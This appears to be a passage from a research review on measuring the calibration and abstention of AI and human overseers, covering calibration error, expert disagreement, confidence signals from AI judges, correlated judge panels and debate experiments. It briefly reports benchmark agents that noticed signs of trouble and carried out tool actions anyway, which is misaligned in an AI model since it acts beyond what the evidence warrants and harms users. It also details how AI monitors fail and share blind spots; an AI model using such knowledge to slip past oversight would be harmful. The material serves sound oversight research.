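Kappa does not account for the overseer's confidence, counts a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad, and still depends on the mix of cases. If half the outputs were unacceptable and the overseer had the same catch and false-alarm rates as before, its kappa would be about 0.76. The catch rate (80% here) and the false-alarm rate (about 4%) are therefore worth reporting as well.

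An overall calibration score can hide poor calibration on one kind of verdict. If an overseer reports 95% confidence every time and is right 95% of the time, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, even if its "acceptable" verdicts are right 99% of the time and its "unacceptable" verdicts only half the time. Similarly, *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) points out that tests of classifiers with many categories often check only the confidence in the top answer and not the probability given to each category. An overseer's calibration should be checked separately for each kind of verdict.

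### Bins, small samples and error bars

ECE can be too low because errors within a bin cancel out. Suppose an overseer's verdicts at 81% confidence are right 89% of the time, and an equal number at 89% confidence are right 81% of the time. In a bin from 80% to 90%, average confidence and average accuracy are both 85%, so the measured error is zero. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the binned error is never larger than the true calibration error. They tested an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins. Finer bins showed that the real error was at least twice as large.

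With few cases, chance raises measured ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated overseer gives 100 verdicts at close to 80% confidence, and these are sorted into ten bins of ten. On average eight verdicts in each bin are right, but seven or nine is also common, and ECE counts the gap between confidence and accuracy as error in either direction. The overseer's measured ECE will be about 10 percentage points on average, or about 3 if all 100 verdicts are in one bin.

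In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) used large-scale simulations to show that a perfectly calibrated model tested on 200 cases regularly appears badly calibrated. The test exaggerated calibration error most for perfectly calibrated models, so a small test would be most misleading for a well-calibrated overseer. They recommend bins with equal numbers of cases instead of bins of equal width. One of their methods keeps adding bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. When they used it to choose among ways of correcting ten image classifiers' confidence, their choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error in seven of the ten cases, compared with three when they used standard expected calibration error (ECE).

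In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) estimate calibration error without bins. They use some of the cases to learn a correction to the model's confidence, then measure how much it helps on the rest. If the model is already calibrated, there is nothing to correct. An imperfect correction finds only part of the error, so the estimate is on average either right or too low. Reporting it next to a binned ECE gives a rough range for the true error, though binned ECE can also be too low. They also prove that no unbiased estimator exists, even in the simplest setting.

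Every score also needs an error bar. If 570 of B's 600 confident verdicts are right, a standard 95% interval for their true accuracy runs from 93% to 96%. With only 60 such verdicts, 57 of them right, it would run from 86% to 98%. For scores without a simple formula, the tester can use the *bootstrap*, which means redrawing the test cases at random with replacement, perhaps 1,000 times, and measuring how much the score varies. An overseer's errors often cluster within a document or agent run, so cases from the same document or run should be redrawn as a group. The bootstrap measures chance variation but does not remove the bias caused by binning.

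Resolution is especially hard to estimate precisely. Siegert simulated a forecaster whose true resolution was 0.029 and tested it on 250 forecasts at a time. The usual estimate was typically off by about 0.009, almost a third of the true value. A tester with 250 labelled cases can probably tell B from A, but not two moderately good overseers from each other.

### When experts dispute the label

Suppose 60 of 100 experts call an output unsafe and 40 call it safe. An overseer that answers "unsafe" with 60% confidence matches the split among the experts. But if the tester counts the majority's answer as correct, the overseer is right on every case like this, and its confidence looks 40 points too low. To appear calibrated, it would have to report 100% confidence even though the experts disagree.

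In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed that expected calibration error (ECE) can mislead when people disagree about the right answer. They used pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. An "oracle" that reported the actual shares of the vote had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of a trained language model that disagreed with the majority on a quarter of the pairs. A common correction, which rescales all the model's confidences in the same way, cut the model's ECE to 0.03. But the average distance between the model's probabilities and the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer of its individual predictions matched the votes closely.

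They propose comparing the overseer's probabilities with the votes case by case. Their strictest measure is

distance = ½ × sum over answers of |overseer's probability − share of experts|

In the example above, an overseer that reports 60% "unsafe" and 40% "safe" scores 0, and one that reports 90% and 10% scores 0.3. Two simpler measures check whether the overseer is as undecided as the experts and whether it ranks the possible answers in the same order as they do.

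All of these need several labels per case, and few testers can collect 100. Testers can instead score the overseer against the label of one randomly chosen expert per case. If an overseer correctly reports 60%, its answer will match that label 60% of the time, so ordinary calibration measures work again, though only on average over many cases.

It makes sense for an overseer's confidence to match the split among experts when reasonable people can differ, for example over whether a joke is offensive. But if experts disagree about whether a program leaks passwords, some of them are wrong, and an overseer that reproduces their split has learned what experts believe rather than whether the program leaks passwords. The tester should then get better evidence, perhaps by running the program. If that is impossible, the tester should leave the case out of the calibration score and report how many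 cases were left out, since these are probably among the hardest.

A confidence of 60% can mean either that the overseer knows the experts are divided or that it doesn't know what they think. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tried to separate the two using 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known biases. A language model predicted the results of 100 rolls from a description of each die, and the rolls stood in for the experts' answers. Lail's estimate of the model's ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the model's actual error and only 0.08 with how evenly the die's results were spread. The result on real votes was less clear because the estimate mostly followed how many labels each case already had.

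### Planting cases that cannot be judged

Experts usually leave a case unlabeled when they cannot decide it, so the test excludes it. The calibration scores therefore don't measure the overseer's confidence on the cases where it should abstain. To measure this, the tester takes a case that the overseer could judge and removes the evidence that the verdict depends on, so that the correct response is to abstain.

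*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of this kind for language models, combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary fact, such as the weight of a dog whose owner asks how much medicine to give it. Others are out of date, depend on personal opinion or leave the user's intention unclear. For three sets of mathematics and science problems, the researchers deleted everything before the final question. Their main score was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Admitting ignorance, adding a caveat and pointing out the missing information all counted as abstaining.

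The tests covered 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions, and larger models did hardly better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, though instructions describing when to abstain helped both kinds. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models have an internal sign that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. An overseer's final verdict may therefore leave out doubts that a tester could find in its written reasoning or internal signals.

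A small language model classified each answer as an abstention or not, and its labels matched people's only 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. A model that refused every question would also get a perfect main score, but Kirichenko and colleagues checked for unnecessary abstention and found little of it.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second problem by pairing its cases. It contains 263 pairs of tasks for AI agents that use software tools, for example to send emails or transfer money. In one version of each task, the agent should act. The other version has a single change, such as a missing detail or two contradictory records, that means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly. Like kappa for accuracy, this score limits the credit an agent can get for abstention by guessing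 or always responding the same way. Always acting or always refusing scores 0%, and guessing without reading the task scores at most 25%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5% of the pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should not. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with 28% of pairs passed, and missing tools the easiest, with 67%. The low score on conflicting evidence is more worrying for oversight, because weighing such evidence is a large part of a judge's work. When the problem appeared only during the task, the agent had seen the sign of trouble in 74% of its failures and went ahead anyway. Each model tried each task only once, and human reviewers considered a few per cent of the sampled pairs badly designed, but neither limitation could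 account for a gap this large.

Both benchmarks test models that answer questions or carry out tasks, but not models that judge another system's work. Their results may not apply to overseers, because a model that invents a missing fact in its own answer might still notice the same gap in another system's answer. The paired design is easy to adapt for testing overseers. One version of a case could include a programming agent's full log, and the other could leave out the test results that the verdict depends on. The overseer would pass the pair if it judged the first version correctly and abstained on the second.

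An expert should confirm that the full version of a test case contains enough information to judge it and that the shortened version does not. The shortened version also has to look ordinary, because an overseer could learn to notice when a problem's whole opening is missing and still overlook a log that lacks one result. Even with careful design, the test covers only gaps that the tester knows about.

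## Obtaining usable confidence from AI judges

A tester can check an overseer's confidence only if it is expressed as a number, and a language model normally returns just a verdict. Developers can get a number from the model's internal probabilities, ask the model to state one, or infer one from how consistently the model answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can have well-calibrated internal probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. A test result therefore applies only to the type of confidence signal tested.

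### The probability of the verdict

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, it computes a score for every token it knows and converts the scores into probabilities. If a judge has to answer "A" or "B", a developer can take the scores of those two tokens, s(A) and s(B), and ignore the rest:

probability of A = e^s(A) ÷ (e^s(A) + e^s(B))

If A's score is 2 higher than B's, A's probability is about 88%, and this is the judge's confidence in the verdict "A". This *label probability* is the signal that requires the least extra computation, because the model computes the scores anyway.

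Companies that sell access to closed models often withhold these probabilities. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) lists what each company provides. OpenAI returned probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 it returned them for only five, and only in some configurations. Google stopped returning them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never returned them for Claude.

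A different problem arises when a judge reasons at length before its verdict. The final token then mostly repeats a conclusion already in the text, so its probability is likely to be close to 100% even when the reasoning is wrong. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) addresses this with a *probe*, a simple formula that uses the model's internal activity at the last token to estimate how likely the verdict is to be right. The developer needs full access to the model, as well as a set of verdicts with reference labels to fit the probe.

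### A stated percentage

Asking the judge to add a percentage to its verdict works with any model and adds only a few tokens. The most common failure is that the number hardly varies. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small instruction-following models that are simply asked for a percentage give a figure near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

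Like Overseer A, such a judge can still look well calibrated. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had four open models compare pairs of answers from three human-preference datasets. The AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.45 and 0.50 in all twelve model-dataset combinations, which is no better than chance. For the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, on MT-Bench, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.484. Label probability had a worse ECE, 0.185, but an AUROC of 0.741. A developer who looked only at calibration error would choose stated confidence, even though it is useless for deciding when to abstain.

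Where token probabilities are available, a developer can get a finer-grained confidence score by averaging over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for the first digit after "0." and treats each digit as the middle of its range, so 8 counts as 0.85. If the model gives 8 and 9 a probability of 50% each, its confidence is 0.90.

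### Agreement across repeated samples

Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so a judge may give different verdicts on the same case. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked each judge for a verdict ten times per case and used the share of answers that gave the most common verdict as its confidence. The method needs no access to token probabilities, but it takes ten times as many model calls. It also measures only how consistent the judge is, so a judge that repeats the same wrong verdict still gets a high confidence score.

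A small number of samples gives a coarse confidence scale. With five samples and two possible verdicts, the winning share can only be 60%, 80% or 100%. When Badshah and colleagues used this share as a confidence score, its AUROC was at or below 0.5 in five of six tests, meaning it was no better than chance at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. Majority verdicts were still more accurate than single ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was right on 84% of the MT-Bench pairs by majority vote, up from 73% with a single verdict.

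### Simulated annotators

Jung and colleagues made the samples differ on purpose. They showed the judge a few example comparisons with the choices of one annotator, asked it to judge a new pair, and then repeated the question with examples from other annotators. The judge's confidence is the highest average probability that any answer receives over these runs:

confidence = largest value, over the possible answers, of the average of P(answer) over all simulated annotators

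Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. The method needs labelled examples and, with five annotators, five calls per case, each with a longer prompt.

Jung and colleagues compared it with simpler signals on chatbot answers (AlpacaEval) and summaries (TL;DR). The judge was GPT-4-turbo, now several generations old.

| Confidence signal | AlpacaEval: ECE | AlpacaEval: AUROC | TL;DR: ECE | TL;DR: AUROC |
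|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Simulated annotators, random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Simulated annotators, majority labels | 0.106 | 0.718 | 0.062 | 0.755 |
| Simulated annotators, individual labels | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

For the row with random labels, Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' choices in the examples with coin flips. On AlpacaEval, this version still achieved about 85% of the reduction in ECE and almost 80% of the gain in AUROC, so most of the benefit there must have come from varying the prompt and averaging the results, and fairly little from imitating people. On the summaries, random labels also lowered ECE but barely changed AUROC, so the real labels supplied nearly all of the small gain in discrimination.

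Simulated annotators helped weaker judges even more. GPT-3.5-turbo's ECE on AlpacaEval fell from 0.293 with label probability to 0.058 with simulated annotators. But when Badshah and colleagues tried the method on two Qwen2.5 models, it gave better ECE but lower AUROC than label probability in all six tests. They counted the five simulated annotators' votes instead of averaging the probabilities, so the coarser scale may explain some of the loss in AUROC.

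### What newer judges show

Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is correct and the other contains a subtle mistake. GPT-4o was right on only 50% of the pairs. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.39 with stated confidence, 0.45 with label probability and 0.47 with ten repeated samples, so none of these signals compensated for its poor accuracy. Models trained in step-by-step reasoning were more accurate and better calibrated. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 77% of the pairs with an ECE of 0.12 for its stated confidence, and o3-mini on 74% with 0.16. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, with accuracies of about 64% and 63%, had ECEs of 0.18 and 0.26.

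Hsiao studied a different task, in which the judge decides whether a single text is faithful to its source. Ten leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each gave a true-or-false verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, following written instructions on what the numbers mean. Their calibration errors ranged from 0.080 to 0.177. Hsiao then added to the prompt a warning that the judge had been overconfident in the past and a request to argue for both "true" and "false" before deciding. The error fell for all ten models, including from 0.112 to 0.044 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.127 to 0.091 for GPT-5.4.

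Nearly all of this improvement came from the warning. Arguing both sides hardly changed calibration, but it led the judges to use more of the scale. The additions slightly lowered the older models' accuracy and slightly raised the newer models' accuracy, so a prompt that suits one generation may not suit the next. Newer models were not generally better calibrated. With the full prompt, GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.041, less than half of GPT-5.4's. Every judge received the same warning regardless of its actual record, and the warning could make a well-calibrated judge underconfident.

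Hsiao concludes that stated confidence is now the better signal for leading models. Hsiao compared it with G-Eval, in which the judge rates a text from 1 to 5 and the developer averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. On news summaries, stated confidence agreed more closely with experts' ratings with each newer GPT model, while G-Eval's results rose and fell. For the GPT-5 models, stated confidence also held up better than G-Eval on the more subjective questions. Only four models, all from OpenAI, returned the probabilities the comparison required.

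This seems to contradict Badshah and colleagues, who found stated confidence worthless. But their judges were open models from 2024 that compared pairs of answers and were given one sentence of instruction about confidence. Hsiao's were mostly larger, newer models that judged single texts with a detailed prompt. Hsiao also did not report AUROC. Until someone varies these factors separately, a developer has to measure the AUROC of stated confidence for the particular judge, prompt and task.

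### Judging a pair in both orders

A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. Its label probability then partly reflects the order of the answers. *Bidirectional Preference Entropy* (BPE), the signal that Badshah and colleagues propose, reduces this effect by asking twice. Suppose that the judge has to compare answers X and Y:

1. The developer shows X first and Y second. The judge gives "the first is better" a probability of 90%, so its probability for X is 0.90.
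2. The developer swaps the answers. The judge gives "the first is better" a probability of 70%, but the first answer is now Y, so its probability for X is 0.30.
3. The average of 0.90 and 0.30 is 0.60. The verdict is X, with a confidence of 0.60.
4. The developer converts the average, p, into an uncertainty score:

uncertainty = −[p × ln p + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)]

For p = 0.60 the uncertainty is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for an evenly split judge. With only the first order, the judge would have chosen X with 90% confidence. If it had given X probabilities of 0.96 and 0.94 in the two orders, the average would be 0.95 and the uncertainty 0.20. SCOPE accepts verdicts whose uncertainty is at or below a threshold. The entropy formula in the last step ranks cases in the same order as the confidence from step 3, so any improvement comes from the averaging.

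The table gives results for one judge, Qwen2.5-14B, on MT-Bench. "Agreement between orders" means checking whether the two verdicts match, without using their probabilities.

| Confidence signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability, one order | 0.234 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 0.114 | 0.450 |
| Five repeated samples | 0.212 | 0.464 |
| Simulated annotators (votes) | 0.182 | 0.600 |
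| Agreement between orders | 0.204 | 0.679 |
| BPE | 0.174 | 0.777 |

This combination is the most favourable of the twelve for BPE. BPE had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than label probability in all twelve, but the gain in AUROC averaged 0.025 and was sometimes as small as 0.001. With Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically to compare answers, label probability had a higher AUROC than BPE on two of three collections, and stated confidence had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on all three. On the difficult pairs in JudgeBench, BPE's AUROC stayed below 0.60 for both models tested.

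BPE takes twice the compute, needs access to token probabilities and applies only to pairs of answers. A confidence of 0.60 could mean either that the judge was unsure in both orders or that position swayed it. Swapping the answers removes only the effect of position, so a judge that prefers long answers will still choose the longer one with high confidence in both orders.

### Why a panel's agreement overstates confidence

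Developers also use panels of different models as judges and treat their agreement as a sign of reliability, since different models may have different biases. But as with Buhl and colleagues' repeated debates, agreement adds little if the judges share a blind spot.

The *effective number of votes* expresses how far a panel falls short of independence. For each case, let a judge's error be 1 if its verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that the errors of k judges all have the same variance v and that every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. The sum of the k errors then has a variance made up of k terms of v and k(k − 1) terms of ρv. Taking the average divides this by k²:

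variance of the average error = v × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] ÷ k

For n independent judges the variance would be v ÷ n. Setting the two expressions equal gives

n = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges. The formula gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, so even a hundred judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

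The nine judges, from seven developers, classified 1,000 pairs of sentences of the kind described earlier, each labeled by 100 people. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such pair in the thousand. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar collections, the best single judge beat the panel. Asking for written reasoning slightly reduced the number of effective votes, to 1.94. Weighted voting and other ways of combining the verdicts recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

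Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of sentences that people disagree about. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the pairs where at least 80% of annotators chose the same label, and Kohli found 1.99 on a set of answer pairs that each had a definite correct choice.

More capable judges may share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 answer pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.41 independent votes. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83, because the two groups tended to fail on different cases. Yet the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the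 original three judges. The effective number of votes measures independence, which a panel can gain by adding less accurate judges.

Hossain and colleagues show that an average correlation can also mislead. When errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops and estimated about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel outperformed every member. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. Kohli found almost no such difference, and the three most similar pairs of judges in that study came from different developers. A developer therefore has to measure correlation on labelled cases rather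 than infer it from which companies made the judges.

### Recalibrating the numbers

A unanimous panel has a vote share of 100%, but Kohli's unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. Someone who knows this can report 91% confidence in them instead. *Recalibration* makes such corrections across the whole confidence scale, using a sample of verdicts with reference labels.

*Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

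new confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

Here s is the raw score, such as a panel's vote share or the logarithm of the odds that the judge's confidence implies. For example, the inflated version of Overseer B reported 99% and 90% confidence when its accuracy was 95% and 57.5%. The log-odds of 99% and 90% are 4.60 and 2.20. With a = 1.10 and b = −2.12, the formula turns them into 95% and 57.5%.

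*Temperature scaling* adjusts only a and leaves b at zero. It cannot correct both of B's numbers, because correcting the 99% requires an a of 0.64 and correcting the 90% requires an a of 0.14.

*Isotonic regression* assumes no particular curve. It groups neighbouring scores and replaces each group's score with its observed accuracy, merging groups so that a higher raw score never gets a lower new one. This flexibility requires more labels. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared these methods on panels of judges and found Platt scaling the most robust default. Isotonic regression overfitted when the panel produced only a few distinct scores, fitting chance patterns in the sample. Developers should therefore check the corrected confidence on labelled cases not used for fitting.

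Isotonic regression can also reduce the differences between scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 300 scores from a panel of medical experts to adjust the scores of three AI judges that had been too strict. The judges' average scores then matched the experts', but the adjustment raised low scores while the maximum stayed at 5, so the scores covered a narrower range.

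None of these methods improves the ranking of cases. Platt scaling keeps the order when a is positive, and isotonic regression can only keep it or create ties. Recalibration would correctly assign 91% confidence to the unanimous verdicts of Kohli's panel, but the 29 wrong verdicts would get the same score as the 290 right ones. Recalibration therefore makes sense only once the developer has a signal that separates right verdicts from wrong ones reasonably well.

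### Which signal suits which task

The choice depends mainly on the form of the verdict and on access to the model. The table lists a starting point for each situation, and the developer should compare this starting point with at least one alternative on labelled cases.

| Judging task | Signal to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers, token probabilities available | BPE, then Platt scaling | Biases that don't depend on order |
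| Comparing two answers with a specialised critic | Label probability or BPE | Stated confidence may carry no information |
| Judging one text with a closed model | Stated confidence, with written instructions and a warning about overconfidence | The numbers may be calibrated but rank cases badly |
| Predicting preferences on which people differ, several annotators per example | Simulated annotators, averaging probabilities | High cost, and weak discrimination with some models |
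| Judging after long written reasoning, full access to the model | A probe | Needs labelled verdicts from the same judge |

For checking difficult proofs, code or arguments, the first step is to find a more capable judge, because with the small models that Badshah and colleagues tested on JudgeBench, every confidence signal did poorly at separating correct judgments from incorrect ones. A panel is worth its cost on such tasks only if its members fail on different cases. If they make the same errors, they will agree unanimously on wrong answers, and the developer will need reference labels from outside the panel to find them.

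## Obtaining usable confidence from human overseers

People usually provide the reference labels, and they make the final decisions on many cases that an AI judge leaves undecided. Like models, people can state how confident they are. Whether their stated confidence is usable depends on how hard the questions are, what advice they have read, and how often they have learned that they were wrong.

### Why weather forecasters do well

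Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed experiments in which people answered questions and said how likely their answers were to be right. On moderately or very hard questions, people were usually overconfident. On easy questions, this overconfidence shrank and could turn into underconfidence. Psychologists call this pattern the *hard-easy effect*.

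Careless reporting alone can produce some of the overconfidence people show on hard questions and the underconfidence they show on easy ones. When a question has two possible answers, nobody should report less than 50% confidence in the answer they chose. If a set of questions is so hard that people are right only half the time, anyone who ever reports more than 50% will look overconfident. If everyone gets every question right, anyone who ever reports less than 100% will look underconfident.

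Weather forecasters are the best-known exception, and they are nearly perfectly calibrated. They forecast the same kind of event every day and soon find out whether it rained. They find out whatever they predicted, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

Overseers of AI rarely get prompt, complete feedback on their judgments. Code reviewers come closest, because a test can expose a mistake within minutes. Someone who judges an argument about the safety of a future model may wait years for an answer, or never get one. Feedback can also be one-sided. A reviewer who blocks an action doesn't find out whether it was harmless. If the reviewer approves a harmful action, the mistake is discovered only if somebody notices the damage.

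Rare failures make this worse. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that people who audit AI systems may see cases that are nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive. If one case in 500 is harmful and an auditor reads 100 a day, the auditor will encounter about 50 harmful cases in a working year. The auditor can learn from the ones they miss only if someone else finds them.

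### Confidence after a debate and after a single adviser

Most of the evidence on human overseers' confidence comes from experiments on debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most of them experienced competitive debaters, who took turns as debaters and judges. The judge chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that only the debaters could read. In a debate, two people defended opposite answers and could quote short passages. In the comparison condition, a single adviser defended one answer, which was wrong half the time. The researchers also ran both conditions with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers.

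Judges gave a probability for each answer before reading any argument and after every round, and they decided when to stop. Their first probabilities were almost always close to 50%, so they had few initial opinions to defend.

Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 sessions with a single human adviser. The expected calibration error (ECE) of their final probabilities was 0.11 after debates and 0.17 after adviser sessions. Small samples inflate ECE, so the smaller number of adviser sessions may account for part of the gap. With GPT-4 as the expert, debate made no clear difference. Accuracy was 78% in 87 debates and 80% in 76 adviser sessions, with ECEs of 0.16 and 0.17.

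The direction of the error also differed below 90% confidence, where judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident with a human adviser. Above 90%, the part of the scale on which abstention depends most, they were overconfident in all four conditions. In human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. A developer who accepted only those verdicts would have cut the error rate from 16% to 12%, although the judges' stated confidence implied an error rate of 5% or less.

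These judges got feedback by seeing the correct answer after each session. But they averaged about 22 sessions (413 sessions among 19 people), spread over four conditions, and a forecaster gets that much practice in a month. The study therefore doesn't show whether longer training would have corrected the judges' calibration at the top of the scale.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used similar stories but had language models do all the arguing. The study started with 30 human judges and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with one another and how well they explained their answers. In the final test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, with confidences limited to between 5% and 95%. They had practised for several weeks but received no feedback after their initial training. They were right 88% of the time after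 debates and 78% after consulting a single adviser.

After debates the judges were underconfident. The cap explains a little of this, because a judge who is always right can still report only 95%. In debates that judges read without taking part, rejecting every verdict below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. From these figures we can work out that the rejected verdicts were right about 77% of the time:

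(0.88 − 0.65 × 0.94) ÷ 0.35 ≈ 0.77

The verdicts that passed the threshold were right more often than those it excluded, but it excluded about three right verdicts for every wrong one. The human judges were underconfident, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when judging the same transcripts.

Khan and colleagues also calculated a Brier score for each judge. The scores varied less between judges after debates than after advice from a single adviser, mainly because judges differed widely in how they handled an adviser defending the wrong answer. A judge's record with one kind of assistance is therefore a poor guide to their calibration with another.

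Unlike the two experiments above, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people who already had strong opinions. Of its 68 participants, half accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. Each judged several factual claims, for a total of 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single AI adviser. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Participants were overconfident in both conditions, especially when their confidence was above 80%.

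The judges' Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after a single adviser. Answering "50%" every time scores 0.25, and a judge who was right 70% of the time and always said "70%" would have scored 0.21. In Murphy's decomposition, miscalibration raised the judges' scores more than their ability to tell good verdicts from bad ones lowered them, even after debates. Their confidence might still rank cases usefully, but it is not reliable as a probability.

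*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, each of whom judged a single case about a little-known scientific or technical development. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

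They also tried confidence thresholds on verdicts given after debates, pooled from two of the experiments. Accuracy was 61.3% without a threshold, 74.0% at a confidence of 75 or more, and 75.0% at 85 or more, which only 27.6% of the verdicts reached. Confidence was therefore informative, but a quarter of the verdicts at 85 or more were still wrong.

The table puts these results in order of accuracy.

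| Condition | Accuracy | Confidence compared with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI debate, Khan and colleagues | 88% | Too low |
| Human debate, Michael and colleagues | 84% | Too low below 90%, too high above |
| Human adviser, Michael and colleagues | 74% | Too high |
| AI debate, Rahman and colleagues | 70% | Too high, especially above 80% |
| AI debate, Carro and colleagues | 61% | Too high at the top of the scale |
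| AI adviser, Rahman and colleagues | 60% | Too high, especially above 80% |

This looks a lot like the hard-easy effect, since judges were underconfident where they were mostly right and overconfident where they often erred. Debate may therefore improve calibration mainly by making the questions easier, without making judges better at noticing what they don't know. The GPT-4 sessions in Michael and colleagues' experiment fit this reading, because debate did not improve accuracy and improved calibration little, if at all. The studies differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. But a developer who measures good calibration on questions that judges find manageable should expect overconfidence on harder ones, where abstention is needed.

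### When checking an answer raises confidence in it

In most of these experiments the adviser was wrong half the time, so judges had reason to be suspicious. A capable model is usually right, which gives its overseer less reason for suspicion. Recchia and colleagues examined what people do in that situation.

Recchia and colleagues first reanalysed transcripts from an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On a test of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly (an average of 4.5 versus 5.6), and accuracy was highest when they had asked it nothing. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can outperform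 both the model alone and people alone even if nobody detects any of the model's errors. The transcripts are suggestive at best, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. A second task, on long stories, did not show the pattern.

Their own main experiment had 106 participants and 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each answer before any advice, again after reading GPT-4's answer, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

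The list did not help. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, so neither group did better than someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer. More worryingly, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, including when it was wrong.

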